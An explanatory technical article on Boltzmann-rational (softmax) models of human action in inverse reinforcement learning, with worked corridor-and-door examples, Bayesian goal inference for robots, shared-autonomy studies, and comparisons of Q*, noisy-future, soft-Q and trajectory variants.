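# Boltzmann-rational models of human action in inverse reinforcement learning

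## What does the model say about how people choose?

Boltzmann rationality is a mathematical model in which a person chooses each available action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value to her. She usually does the best thing, fairly often does something nearly as good, and seldom makes a serious mistake. Researchers in robotics and machine learning use the model in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), where a program infers what a person wants from her actions. They also use it to predict behavior, such as where a pedestrian near a drone will walk next. The name comes from the Boltzmann distribution in physics, which gives the probability of finding a system in a state of a given energy. The model is also called the softmax model, noisy rationality or, in economics, the logit model.

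The Boltzmann-rational model has long been a default. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) used it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to infer rewards from an expert's actions, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) still calls it the standard model.

### States, rewards and Q-values

To put a number on an action's value, one needs a description of the situation the person is in. The usual one is the Markov decision process (MDP). As Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it, an MDP consists of:

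- a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment, such as where the person stands;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities T(s′|s,a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R, which gives the immediate gain or loss from an action in a state;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts for 7.29.

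"Reward" here measures what the person cares about. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of each action. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected total of discounted reward for someone who takes action a in state s and then carries on in some stated way. For Q* the continuation is optimal, meaning that she makes the best choice at every later step (other kinds of Q-value assume a less perfect future). Q* obeys the Bellman equation, which splits the future into the next step and everything after it:

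Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q*(s′,a′)

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states.

For example, a person at a junction in a building is on her way to door A. Reaching the door is worth 4 to her, each length of corridor she walks subtracts 1 for effort, and she does not discount (γ = 1). The door is two lengths away if she turns left and three if she goes straight on, so Q*(left) = 4 − 2 = 2 and Q*(straight) = 4 − 3 = 1. To the right is a dead end one length long. If she turns right, she has to walk one length in and one length back, and the best she can do from the junction is then 2, so the Bellman equation gives Q*(right) = −1 − 1 + 2 = 0.

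IRL reverses this planning process by inferring rewards from behaviour. In 1998, Stuart Russell defined the problem as finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. Ramachandran and Amir repeat this definition. At the junction, an observer with a floor plan sees the person turn left and would like to infer that she wants door A rather than, say, the canteen. Even in the best case, the answer is not unique. Arora and Doshi point out that a reward function that is zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because every action is then optimal.

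### Why IRL cannot assume perfect choice

Inferring rewards from actions requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how the reward function produces the policy. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) lists Boltzmann rationality among the most common models. The simplest assumption is that people choose optimally. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) aims to extract a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes this as still the typical assumption.

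If the model assumes that people always act optimally, a single mistake can rule out the true reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that a policy is optimal if and only if it puts all its probability on actions with the highest Q*, so every other action has probability 0. Suppose the person passes the junction ten times, turns left nine times and once, while distracted, goes straight on. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of ten probabilities. Under the true reward function, left is strictly better, so the probability of going straight is zero and the product is zero too. Bayes' rule then gives the true reward function a probability of zero, and further left turns cannot raise it. The only reward functions that remain possible are those that make left and straight exactly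 equal, including the all-zero function, which is the least informative hypothesis available.

If a model assumes that people act optimally, sometimes no reward function can explain what they do. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. Each day of delay makes her slightly worse off, so an optimal Alice would do the task on day one or never. A model that assumes she is optimal therefore assigns probability zero to what she does, however much or little she cares about the task.

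Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call perfect rationality a strong assumption that rarely holds in reality. Kim and colleagues mention limited skill, limited resources and corrupted data as reasons why demonstrations fall short. They give each demonstrator a tolerance ε and keep every reward function under which her behaviour loses at most ε compared with the best possible. This method doesn't need a model of how errors arise, but it excludes the true reward if ε is smaller than her actual loss under that reward. Boltzmann rationality instead assigns a probability to each particular mistake.

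### The formula

The model states that the probability of action a in state s is

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s,b))

The numerator turns the value of action a into a positive weight. The denominator adds up the weights of all the actions b that are open to her, so that the probabilities sum to 1. The rationality coefficient β, which is zero or positive, sets how sharply choice favours higher Q-values. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used the formula to steer a small drone around a walking person, and they give the common reading of the extremes. At β = 0 she picks uniformly at random and ignores value altogether; as β goes to infinity she becomes a perfect optimiser. (They themselves prefer to treat β as a measure of how far the robot should trust its model of her.)

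When β = 1, the weights at the junction are e² ≈ 7.39 for left, e ≈ 2.72 for straight and 1 for right. Dividing each weight by their sum, 11.11, gives the probabilities in the middle column below.

| Action | Q-value | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 0.333 | 0.665 | 0.950 |
| Straight | 1 | 0.333 | 0.245 | 0.047 |
| Right | 0 | 0.333 | 0.090 | 0.002 |

With β = 1, she misses the best route on about a third of her walks, and with β = 3, on about one in twenty. All three actions have nonzero probability at any finite β, so the absent-minded walk is now only a bit surprising and doesn't rule out Door A.

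Only differences between Q-values matter. Divide one probability by another and the denominator cancels:

P(left|s) / P(straight|s) = exp(β(Q(s,left) − Q(s,straight)))

At β = 1 these odds are e to 1, and they would be the same with Q-values of 102, 101 and 100. *The paradox of monotone structural QRE* (2019) notes the same property of the logistic form in game theory. Bajgar and colleagues observe that in IRL, adding a constant to the Q-values leaves the probability of the recorded actions unchanged, so those probabilities alone cannot determine the Q-values' overall level.

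Q-values can also be negative, because the odds depend only on the gaps between them. In the drone problem of Fisac and colleagues, the Q-value of a step is minus its length, minus the straight-line distance from there to the goal. For a walker five metres away, a one-metre step towards the goal has a Q-value of −5, a step sideways about −6.1 and a step backwards −7. These gaps are close to those at the junction, so the odds are close to the odds there. Doubling every Q-value does change the odds, and has the same effect as doubling β.

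In the model, a person's choices depend only on the differences in reward between options, not on the overall level of reward. This is not obviously true of people. If effort is proportional to time, the model predicts that a person will take a one-minute detour exactly as often on a two-minute walk as on a two-hour one.

### The weaker assumption underneath

Ramachandran and Amir first assume only that the larger Q*(s,a) is, the more likely the expert is to choose a. They then adopt the exponential formula because it satisfies this assumption and "is easy to reason with". There are more principled arguments for the exponential, but someone can accept the initial assumption and still reject the exponential.

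Economists who study games have made "more likely" precise in two ways. Monotonicity requires that, of two actions in the same situation, the one with the higher expected payoff be at least as probable. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) calls this expectation-monotonicity and stresses that people need not calculate expected payoffs exactly to satisfy it, only well enough to choose better actions more often. The logit form satisfies it, and so does probit, where the person adds normally distributed noise to each value and takes the highest. Responsiveness, as defined in *Empirical Equilibrium* (2018), requires that an action's probability strictly rise when its payoff rises and the other payoffs stay the same.

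Many rules that are not exponential also meet both conditions. Suppose a walker chooses at the junction with probability proportional to Q + 1, so that she goes left half the time, straight a third of the time and right a sixth of the time. If 100 is added to all her Q-values, she chooses almost uniformly, whereas a Boltzmann-rational walker's choice probabilities stay the same. Boltzmann rationality therefore assumes that only the differences between Q-values matter. Probit shares this assumption, which does not follow from the idea that better actions are likelier. Malik and colleagues assume even less for their algorithm, requiring only that the person's policy be some function of her Q-values, and they give Boltzmann rationality as one popular example.

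### Errors that ignore cost

One natural model of human error violates responsiveness. A person works out the best action and takes it, except that with a fixed probability ε she picks at random among all her options. Machine learning researchers call this the ε-greedy rule. Economists call the random choices trembles, and *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) interprets them as mistakes that a utility-maximiser makes at the moment of choice. *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice* (2026) models people with this rule throughout and uses the softmax only as a robustness check.

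If ε is about 0.5, the slipping walker turns left with probability 0.665, just like the Boltzmann-rational walker at β = 1. She goes straight or right with probability about 0.17 each, which differs modestly from the 0.245 and 0.090 in the table. The difference is larger if the right turn leads to a stairwell whose door locks behind her, and its Q-value falls to −10. The Boltzmann probability of turning right then drops to between four and five in a million, but the slipping walker still goes there one time in six. If instead a new shortcut raises the Q-value of going straight to 1.9, the Boltzmann-rational walker goes straight 44% of the time and left 49%, because going straight is now almost as good as turning left, while the slipping walker's probabilities stay the same.

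*Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing* (2019) makes the same complaint about uniform picks in a program's own action selection, since a random pick lands on the worst action as readily as on the best, and recommends the softmax where the worst actions have bad consequences. (Its own experiments used ε-greedy anyway, for simplicity.)

Which rule fits better presumably depends on where the errors come from. Someone choosing a route can easily overlook a slightly longer corridor but will hardly overlook a locked stairwell, which favours Boltzmann rationality. Pressing the wrong button by accident, or a fault in the recording, doesn't depend on the consequences, which favours a model of uniform slips. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) lists models with rare deviations from rational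 behaviour as an alternative to the Boltzmann one. The choice of model greatly affects what a robot infers. If it sees the person enter the stairwell, it has overwhelming evidence that it is wrong about what they want if it assumes Boltzmann rationality, but only weak evidence if it assumes uniform slips, because one slip is enough to explain the action.

### In what sense this is bounded rationality

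Bounded rationality is the idea that people decide with limited time, information and computing power, and so fall short of the ideal in ways that reflect those limits. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes Boltzmann rationality as one of the simplest variations on the naive assumption that humans are completely rational. "Simplest" is fair, because the formula describes the errors of a limited chooser without modelling the thinking that produces them. It even assumes that the hard part of the thinking, working out the value of each option, has been done correctly. The value of 0 for the right turn already reflects the whole route, including the dead end and the return, and the formula only adds randomness to the choice between correctly valued options.

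In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) object that the model makes the probability of an action depend on its true value and not on how hard that value was to find. They illustrate this with behavior that Boltzmann rationality cannot account for, in a maze with an orange star and a blue one. The agent goes for the orange star when both are easy to reach, but settles for the blue one when finding the orange star takes a harder search, even though the best path isn't any longer than before.

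Suppose the left-hand route at the junction still takes two lengths of corridor but now involves an unmarked side passage that most visitors miss. Q*(left) is still 2, so at β = 1 the model still predicts a 0.665 probability of turning left. A lower β would predict more mistakes here, but if the visitor has a single β for the whole building, it would also predict more mistakes at every well-signposted junction.

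## How does a robot predict actions without learning a policy?

The robot uses Boltzmann rationality to compute the probability of each human action from a reward function, β and the dynamics (the transition probabilities of the MDP). These probabilities define a policy, but the robot doesn't estimate that policy from recordings of people. It needs the probabilities only for states that the person might reach within the period it is predicting.

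### How much is left to learn

In a building with 100 states and five possible actions in each, a policy is a table of 500 probabilities. The robot would have to estimate 400 of them, since the five in each state must sum to 1. If it instead assumes that the person is heading for some goal by the shortest route, apart from Boltzmann errors, it only has to estimate her goal and β. It can then calculate the whole table from the goal, β and the floor plan.

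This saving comes from the narrow assumption about rewards, not from the exponential. A reward function that could take any value for any action in any state would also have 500 numbers. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) make the same point about neural networks in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*: a reward model flexible enough to fit anything is equivalent to imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce recorded behaviour, and it loses the advantage of needing little data.

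Designers either write the reward function by hand or fit a few weights to earlier demonstrations, and Fisac and colleagues allow for both. Methods that don't learn a policy still usually rely on some data about people. For example, *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) calibrates its model of a noisily rational user on 1,968 cursor movements with known targets. The model scores each input by how far it departs from the best one for a given goal.

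### The algorithm

The robot goes through five steps.

1. It lists the goals that the person might have, or more generally the reward functions, and gives each a prior probability.
2. For each candidate, it computes the Q-values. On a small map, the standard method is value iteration: start with a value of zero everywhere, apply the Bellman equation to every state, and repeat until the values stop changing.
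3. It puts the Q-values into the softmax formula. This gives one policy per candidate, P(a|s,g), where g is the goal.
4. When the person acts, it multiplies the probability of each goal by the probability that someone with that goal would have taken this action, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule.
5. It predicts where she will be. For each goal, it starts from her present position and applies

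P(s′ at time t+1 | g) = Σ_s Σ_a P(s at time t | g) · P(a|s,g) · T(s′|s,a)

once for every time step. It then averages the resulting maps, weighting each goal by its current probability.

The robot can do the first three steps in advance and repeat the last two after every action. Fisac and colleagues use the recursion in step 5 to calculate how likely a walker is to occupy each patch of floor at each future moment, so their drone can keep its risk of collision below 1%.

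Many other systems rely on the same Bayesian update. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) surveys them and points out that they are mostly passive, since the robot works out what a person wants only after she has acted. (Some researchers therefore have the robot do something that prompts a revealing response.)

### Two doors

Suppose builders extend the dead end on the right of the junction until it reaches a second door, B, two lengths away. The corridor straight ahead now splits near its far end and leads to either door in three lengths. The walk ends at whichever door the person reaches, and only the one she wants is worth 4 to her. The Q-values for left, straight and right are still 2, 1 and 0 if she wants door A, but they are 0, 1 and 2 if she wants door B.

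The robot considers the two doors equally likely and assumes β = 1. Someone who wants door A turns left with probability 0.665, and someone who wants door B does so with probability 0.090, so the robot expects a left turn with probability 0.378, the average of the two. The person turns left, and Bayes' rule gives

P(door A | left) = (0.5 × 0.665) / (0.5 × 0.665 + 0.5 × 0.090) = 0.881

If she then reaches a second junction with the same Q-values, still heading for the same door, the predicted chance that she turns left again is 0.881 × 0.665 + 0.119 × 0.090 = 0.597. A single observation at the first junction has raised the robot's prediction from 0.378, even though it has never seen her at the second.

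If she turns left again, the probability that she wants door A rises to 0.982, and the predicted chance of a third left turn rises to 0.655. That chance can never exceed 0.665, which is the model's probability of a left turn by someone who certainly wants door A. If she turns right at the second junction, the two observations cancel and the doors are equally likely again. Going straight would leave the robot's belief unchanged, because it is equally probable for either goal.

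How fast the robot learns therefore depends on where the goals lie. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) optimises the positions of objects on a table so that a robot with a Boltzmann-rational model can tell quickly and reliably which object a person is steering towards. The robot commits to a goal once that goal's probability passes a threshold.

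For step 5, suppose someone wants door A and has gone one length to the left. The Q-values are 4 − 1 = 3 for going on to the door and −1 + 2 = 1 for turning back, so she goes on with probability 0.881. The probability that she is at door A two lengths after leaving the junction is 0.665 × 0.881 = 0.586. Adding up the other two-step paths in the same way gives 0.224 for being back at the junction, 0.179 for being further along the corridor straight ahead and 0.011 for being at door B. Before the first turn, when both goals are equally likely, averaging over them gives each door a probability of 0.298.

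A probability of 0.224 for turning round within two lengths of corridor looks too high for a person with somewhere to go. It is this high because the model draws a new error at every step, and β = 1 makes errors frequent. At β = 3, the same probability is below 0.01. A value of β that gives believable choices at a junction can therefore give an implausibly hesitant walk if the robot applies it to every length of corridor.

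### What the robot must already have

Step 2 requires solving a separate planning problem for each candidate. For the building with 100 states, one sweep of value iteration updates 500 Q-values. With γ = 0.9, each sweep reduces the largest remaining error by at least a tenth, so 44 sweeps reduce it at least a hundredfold. That makes 22,000 updates per goal, which a computer does almost instantly. But the number of states multiplies with every new dimension. An arm with six joints, each in one of ten positions, has a million states, not counting the positions of any object it might pick up.

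Researchers often avoid the problem by choosing rewards for which the Q-values have a simple formula, such as the straight-line distances in the drone study. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) does no planning. Its user model, which the paper describes as widely used, applies the softmax to the immediate reward of a single action, which is how much closer the action brings the arm to the goal, minus a penalty for effort. This is fast, but a straight line ignores obstacles, so a robot using this model in the building might expect the person to walk straight toward the wall between her and the door. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) instead speeds up the computation so that a robot can keep probabilities for both the person's goal and β.

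The robot also has to use the right dynamics. It plans with its own map, so its predictions can be wrong when the person's map is different. Suppose the left-hand corridor is closed and the robot knows this. It predicts that someone who wants door A will go straight on. A visitor who has not heard about the closure will probably turn left, walk up to the barrier and come back. The robot would count her left turn as a mistake, although it was the best choice given what she knew.

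The hardest requirement to meet is that the true goal be among the candidates. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), a paper on robot arms that help people with tasks no one has specified in advance, calls the choice of candidate goals critical. Earlier systems kept the list short by including only goals that were plausible in the current scene.

Suppose the person is heading for a lift that is not on the list, and her route takes her left at three junctions like the first. The robot's probability for door A rises to 0.998, even though she is not going there, because Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with each other. Three left turns are 403 times as probable for someone who wants door A as for someone who wants door B, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that she wants something else. The mistake may not become apparent until she walks past door A.

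Even with a correct list of destinations, the robot's model can be too narrow if the reward function leaves out something else that matters to the person. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a walker who steps around spilled coffee that is missing from the robot's model. Their robot responds by lowering its estimate of β, which spreads out its predictions.

### Planning compared with behaviour cloning

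Behaviour cloning, the obvious alternative, learns a policy directly from recorded pairs of states and actions, without a reward function or a planner. Fisac and colleagues note that researchers have used this kind of supervised learning to predict human behaviour including arm movements, assembly work and driving.

Learning a policy takes much more data. If the true probability of a right turn at the junction is 0.090, the robot has to watch about 90 people pass to estimate it with a standard error of 0.03. Doing the same for 100 states takes about 9,000 recorded actions. A neural network can manage with fewer because it can treat similar places alike, but Laidlaw and Dragan still describe a lengthy process of collecting data, cleaning it and choosing features. The planner needs no recordings from the building if its designers already know the reward function.

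Planning also transfers more easily to a new place, because changing the map changes the predictions. Suppose a sign at the junction shows that the left-hand corridor is closed. For someone who wants door A, going straight on still has a Q-value of 1. Turning right now has a Q-value of −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, because the best she can do after returning to the junction is 1. The planner therefore predicts that she goes straight on with probability 0.881. A table learned before the closure would still predict a left turn. Removing the left turn and rescaling the other probabilities gives 0.731 for going straight on, which is too low because the closure also reduced the Q-value of turning right. A cloned policy could get this right only if its training data included closures and its inputs showed them. Laidlaw and Dragan say that policies learned in one environment may not transfer to others, though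 they add that researchers are working on this.

Cloning predicts better when people do things that no listed reward explains. If half the recorded visitors go to the lift, a cloned policy will predict this even if nobody thought to list the lift as a goal. The same goes for habits. Laidlaw and Dragan describe a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the robot has already been given her destination and preferences, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day, with the same confidence as on the first.

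Once the reward function and β are fixed, the model treats every departure from the best action as an independent random error, so past errors don't help predict later ones. In the two-door example, one left turn changed the prediction for the next junction because the robot was unsure of the goal and the turn was evidence about it. A planner can learn from what a person does only by updating its beliefs about what she wants, about β or about the world.

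*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) combines the two approaches. It trains a separate policy for each goal by imitation, then updates the probabilities of the goals by Bayes' rule, according to how closely the person's input resembles the action each policy would take. Steps 4 and 5 therefore need a policy for each goal, but that policy can come from any source, not just a planner. To add a goal, a planner needs a new reward function, while an imitation learner needs new demonstrations.

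Planning seems clearly better when a robot is new to a building, because there is no recorded behavior from that building to clone. The case for planning weakens as recordings accumulate, and it weakens faster where people have habits that their goals don't explain.

### Predicting pedestrians

Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, applied this approach to people walking near a robot. They assumed that people move efficiently towards destinations, and they learned from observed walks how costly different features of the environment are to a pedestrian. They took their model of how people choose trajectories from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues. In that model, the probability of a whole trajectory falls exponentially as its cost rises.

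The robot therefore learns how strongly people avoid each feature of their surroundings rather than which way they turn at a particular spot, so the method can generalise to a room with rearranged furniture or to a different environment. To plan its own path, the robot computes the probability that someone will occupy each location at each moment and penalises locations that are likely to be occupied. It can then trade off its travel time against the disruption to pedestrians.

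### Helping someone reach an unknown goal

In shared control, also called shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot adds movements of its own. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) presents such a system for picking up objects when the robot isn't told which object the person wants.

They wrote the user's cost function by hand (a cost is a reward with the sign reversed). Each moment costs a fixed amount while the hand is far from the object, and the cost falls in proportion to distance once the hand is close. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues explain in a longer paper, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), that this matches the behavior they observed, in which users move quickly and steadily at first and then slow down to line up the grasp. They admit that it is "by no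 means the best cost function", but it lets the robot calculate the values with a formula and so update its beliefs and its movements 50 times a second.

The robot updates its beliefs from the joystick input alone and ignores how the arm moved, because the robot itself causes part of that movement. Suppose the robot suspects that the person wants the cup, so it moves the arm towards it. If it then counted this movement as evidence, it would become more confident that she wants the cup without having learned anything from her.

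To decide how to help, the robot computes the cost of each possible movement for every goal and averages these costs, weighted by the probabilities of the goals. If the cup and the block both lie ahead, moving forward is useful for both, so the robot can start before identifying which one the user wants. The need to choose helpful movements is another reason to predict with a cost function. A cloned policy can predict the next push of the joystick, but it contains no measure of what the user is trying to achieve, so the robot has nothing to minimise. Javdani and colleagues say that other predictors would have worked in their framework, and that they chose this one because the robot could optimise the user's own cost.

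In the first study, ten people with experience in robotics picked up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each of two systems. The comparison system, based on earlier work by Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa, used the same prediction algorithm but helped people reach only the most likely object, and only once its confidence was high enough. People finished significantly faster with the new system (p = 0.006) and used the joystick less (p = 0.021). Since both systems used the same predictor, the result supports acting on the whole range of possible goals, but it does not show that the predictor is better than a learned policy.

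Yet the participants did not prefer the faster system. Their average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (preferring the comparison system) to 7 (preferring the new one), which was not a statistically significant preference. They felt significantly more in control with the comparison system, and one participant said the new system felt like "it has a mind of its own". Those who disliked the new system often pushed against the robot's movements, which suggested to the researchers that the robot's strategy differed from the participants'. If so, the robot may have identified the right object but used the wrong cost function.

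For a harder task in the second study, Javdani and colleagues had 23 able-bodied people use a commercial assistive arm to position a fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time, so users had to keep switching between modes. Each participant made five attempts with each of four methods: no help, the comparison system, the new system and full autonomy.

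The comparison system helped only 31% of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to start. It measured confidence by the distance to the nearest target, so this delay doesn't measure how long it took for one goal to become clearly more probable than the others. People succeeded significantly more often with the new system than with no help (p = 0.021) or with the comparison system (p = 0.0498, just below the usual 0.05 threshold). They also preferred it to the comparison system this time. Both studies assume that people steer as if the robot were not helping, but some participants in the first study clearly changed how they steered. They let the robot move mostly on its own and corrected it only when it headed for the wrong object.

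## Which Q-values is the person assumed to act on?

To use the Boltzmann formula, a robot needs a Q-value for each action, and a Q-value depends on what the person does afterwards. The calculations so far used Q*. They therefore assumed that a walker who misses the best route a third of the time will make no mistakes at all after her current step. Other versions keep the exponential but assume a different future, or apply it to whole sequences of actions. There are four main versions:

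- The Q* model applies the softmax to Q*. The person may err now but acts optimally from the next step on.
- The noisy-future model applies the softmax to the Q-values of the person's own noisy policy, so the value of an action allows for the mistakes she will make later.
- The soft-Q model applies the softmax to soft Q-values, which add to the expected reward a bonus for how spread out her later choices are. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, introduced this approach, and IRL researchers know it as maximum causal entropy.
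- The trajectory model gives each whole trajectory, meaning a complete sequence of states and actions, a probability proportional to exp(β × total reward). Ziebart and colleagues introduced it in 2008 as maximum entropy IRL.

Readers can't tell from the name "Boltzmann rationality" which version a paper uses. Laidlaw and Dragan use it for the trajectory model. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, uses it for the softmax formula and argues that the formula should be used with soft Q-values. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, cite the 2010 paper on causal entropy when they describe a Boltzmann-rational person, but their Q-values contain the ordinary maximum, so they are using the Q* model. Levine, Koltun and Popović, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, call the soft-Q equations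 "Maximum Entropy IRL".

### A ledge and a detour

Suppose a walker can cross a ledge or take a detour worth 4 to her. Partway along the ledge, she takes either a good step, worth 5, or a misstep, worth −5. There is no discounting, and β = 0.2, so she makes mistakes fairly often.

Once she is on the ledge, all four models agree. The two steps differ by 10, so she steps well with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.881. The disagreement is about how much the ledge is worth before she sets out. The Q* model takes the better of the two outcomes, 5. The noisy-future model takes the average over what she will really do, 0.881 × 5 − 0.119 × 5 = 3.81. The soft-Q model uses the soft Bellman equation:

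V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(βQ(s,a))

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Here V(s) is the soft value of being in state s, and the logarithm is natural. The equation is the ordinary Bellman equation with the maximum over actions replaced by the log of a sum of exponentials (log-sum-exp). As β goes to infinity, this expression turns into the maximum. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the soft equations then become the standard ones. The 2010 paper calls the log-sum-exp itself a "softmax", but most papers use that word for the choice rule. For the ledge, the soft value is 5 × log(e¹ + e⁻¹) = 5.63.

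| Model | Value of the ledge | Probability of taking it |
|---|---|---|
| Q* | 5 | 0.550 |
| Noisy future | 3.81 | 0.490 |
| Soft Q | 5.63 | 0.581 |
| Trajectory | not used | 0.581 |

The trajectory model assigns weights to three complete trajectories, so it doesn't require a value for the ledge. The weights are e¹ for the ledge and a good step, e⁻¹ for the ledge and a misstep, and e^0.8 for the detour. The two trajectories that start on the ledge have a combined probability of 0.581, the same as in the soft-Q model.

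The models give similar probabilities but differ on which option she favours. Only the noisy-future walker prefers the detour, because only she treats her own clumsiness as a drawback. At β = 1, missteps are so rare that all three values of the ledge are within 0.001 of 5, and the models no longer differ on which option she favours.

The models also predict different behaviour at very low β. As β approaches 0, the Q* and noisy-future walkers' choices become uniform over the two actions, so the probability of taking the ledge approaches 1/2. The soft-Q and trajectory walkers' choices become uniform over the three trajectories, two of which begin on the ledge, so the probability approaches 2/3.

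### Why a bad option counts as a gain

The ledge has a soft value of 5.63, even though no option there is worth more than 5, because the misstep raises it. If the good step were the only option, the soft value would be exactly 5. The misstep adds e⁻¹, or 0.37, to the sum inside the logarithm. An exponential is always positive, so every additional option raises the sum, however bad the option is. Even a misstep worth −20 would raise the soft value from 5 to 5.03.

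The equation has an equivalent form that makes the bonus visible:

V(s) = Σ_a P(a|s) Q(s,a) + (1/β) H(s)

H(s) is the entropy of her choice, −Σ_a P(a|s) log P(a|s), which is zero when she is certain to take one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. At the last choice on the ledge, the first term is the noisy-future value, 3.81, and the entropy term adds about 1.83. Pitis points out that without the entropy term, adding an option can lower the value of a choice.

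Whether the bonus makes sense depends on what the randomness represents. Pitis calls it an option premium, the value of being able to choose an action instead of having it imposed, and derives it from axioms meant as design principles for artificial agents, not as a description of people. The idea is still reasonable for some human choices. A walker may pick the street with more shops because she likes having somewhere to stop, even if the robot's reward function leaves shops out. But the chance of falling off a ledge doesn't make it more appealing to her. If her errors are physical slips that she can foresee, the noisy-future model seems the better description, and a robot that uses soft Q-values will overestimate how often she risks the ledge.

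The bonus in the soft-Q model can also be read as a result of the modeller's attempt to assume as little as possible about the person's behaviour, rather than as part of her motives. The clearest case is a choice between several routes.

### Three equally good routes

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference between the Q* model and the trajectory model with three routes from A to B that all have the same reward. Routes 1 and 2 share their first step and then split, and route 3 is separate from the start. In the Q* model, the two possible first steps have the same Q*, so each has probability 1/2. Someone who takes the shared step is then equally likely to follow route 1 or route 2, so those routes have probability 1/4 each, and route 3 has 1/2. In the trajectory model, routes with equal rewards have equal probabilities, so each route has 1/3.

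The Q* model's probabilities depend on where the roads fork. If three separate roads leave B, each route has probability 1/3 on the return journey, although the routes are the same as before. The bias can even make the worst route the most likely. Suppose β = 1, routes 1 and 2 are worth 0, and route 3 is worth −0.5. The Q* model gives the step shared by routes 1 and 2 a probability of 0.622, so those routes get 0.311 each, while route 3 gets 0.378. In the trajectory model, routes 1 and 2 get 0.384 each and route 3 gets 0.233.

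The Q* model divides probability among the options at each fork without comparing them with routes that branched off earlier, so routes through places with many forks get less probability. Researchers in sequence labelling call this problem label bias.

Soft Q-values remove the bias. The shared step leads to two options of equal value, so its soft Q-value is higher than that of route 3 by (1/β) log 2. The softmax formula multiplies this difference by β, so β cancels and the shared step is exactly twice as likely as route 3. The shared step therefore has probability 2/3, which is split evenly between its two routes, and each of the three routes has probability 1/3. This disagreement remains however large β is, unlike the one about the ledge.

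The same thing happens in general, as Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove for deterministic dynamics, where each action in a given state has only one possible outcome. In the soft-Q model, the probability of an action is exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s))). With no discounting, Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the soft value of the next state. To get the probability of a whole trajectory, one multiplies these factors, which means adding their exponents:

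β[(r₀ + V₁ − V₀) + (r₁ + V₂ − V₁) + …] = β(r₀ + r₁ + … − V₀)

Each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. This leaves the total reward minus a constant that is the same for every trajectory from that starting point, as in the trajectory model. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also states that the two models are identical when dynamics are deterministic.

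With a discount factor below 1, the values don't cancel in this way, so the two models no longer match exactly. Gleave and Toyer get a similar formula by raising the probability of each later action to a power that shrinks with time, but the results don't add up to 1 as probabilities must.

The Q* model can predict choices better than the trajectory model at some forks, though. If routes 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a fountain they pass, a pedestrian may well think of them as one route, and the Q* model's probability of 1/2 for route 3 is then more accurate.

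Counting trajectories can also go wrong when paths can be any length. In a large street network where every intersection offers three ways on and each block has a reward of −1, there are roughly 3ⁿ paths of n blocks, each with a weight of e^(−βn). If β is below log 3, or about 1.1, the number of paths grows faster than their weights shrink, so the sum over all paths is infinite and the model has no valid probabilities. The 2008 paper notes that this can happen even when every state has a negative reward, but that the reward weights that best fit people who reach their destinations avoid the problem.

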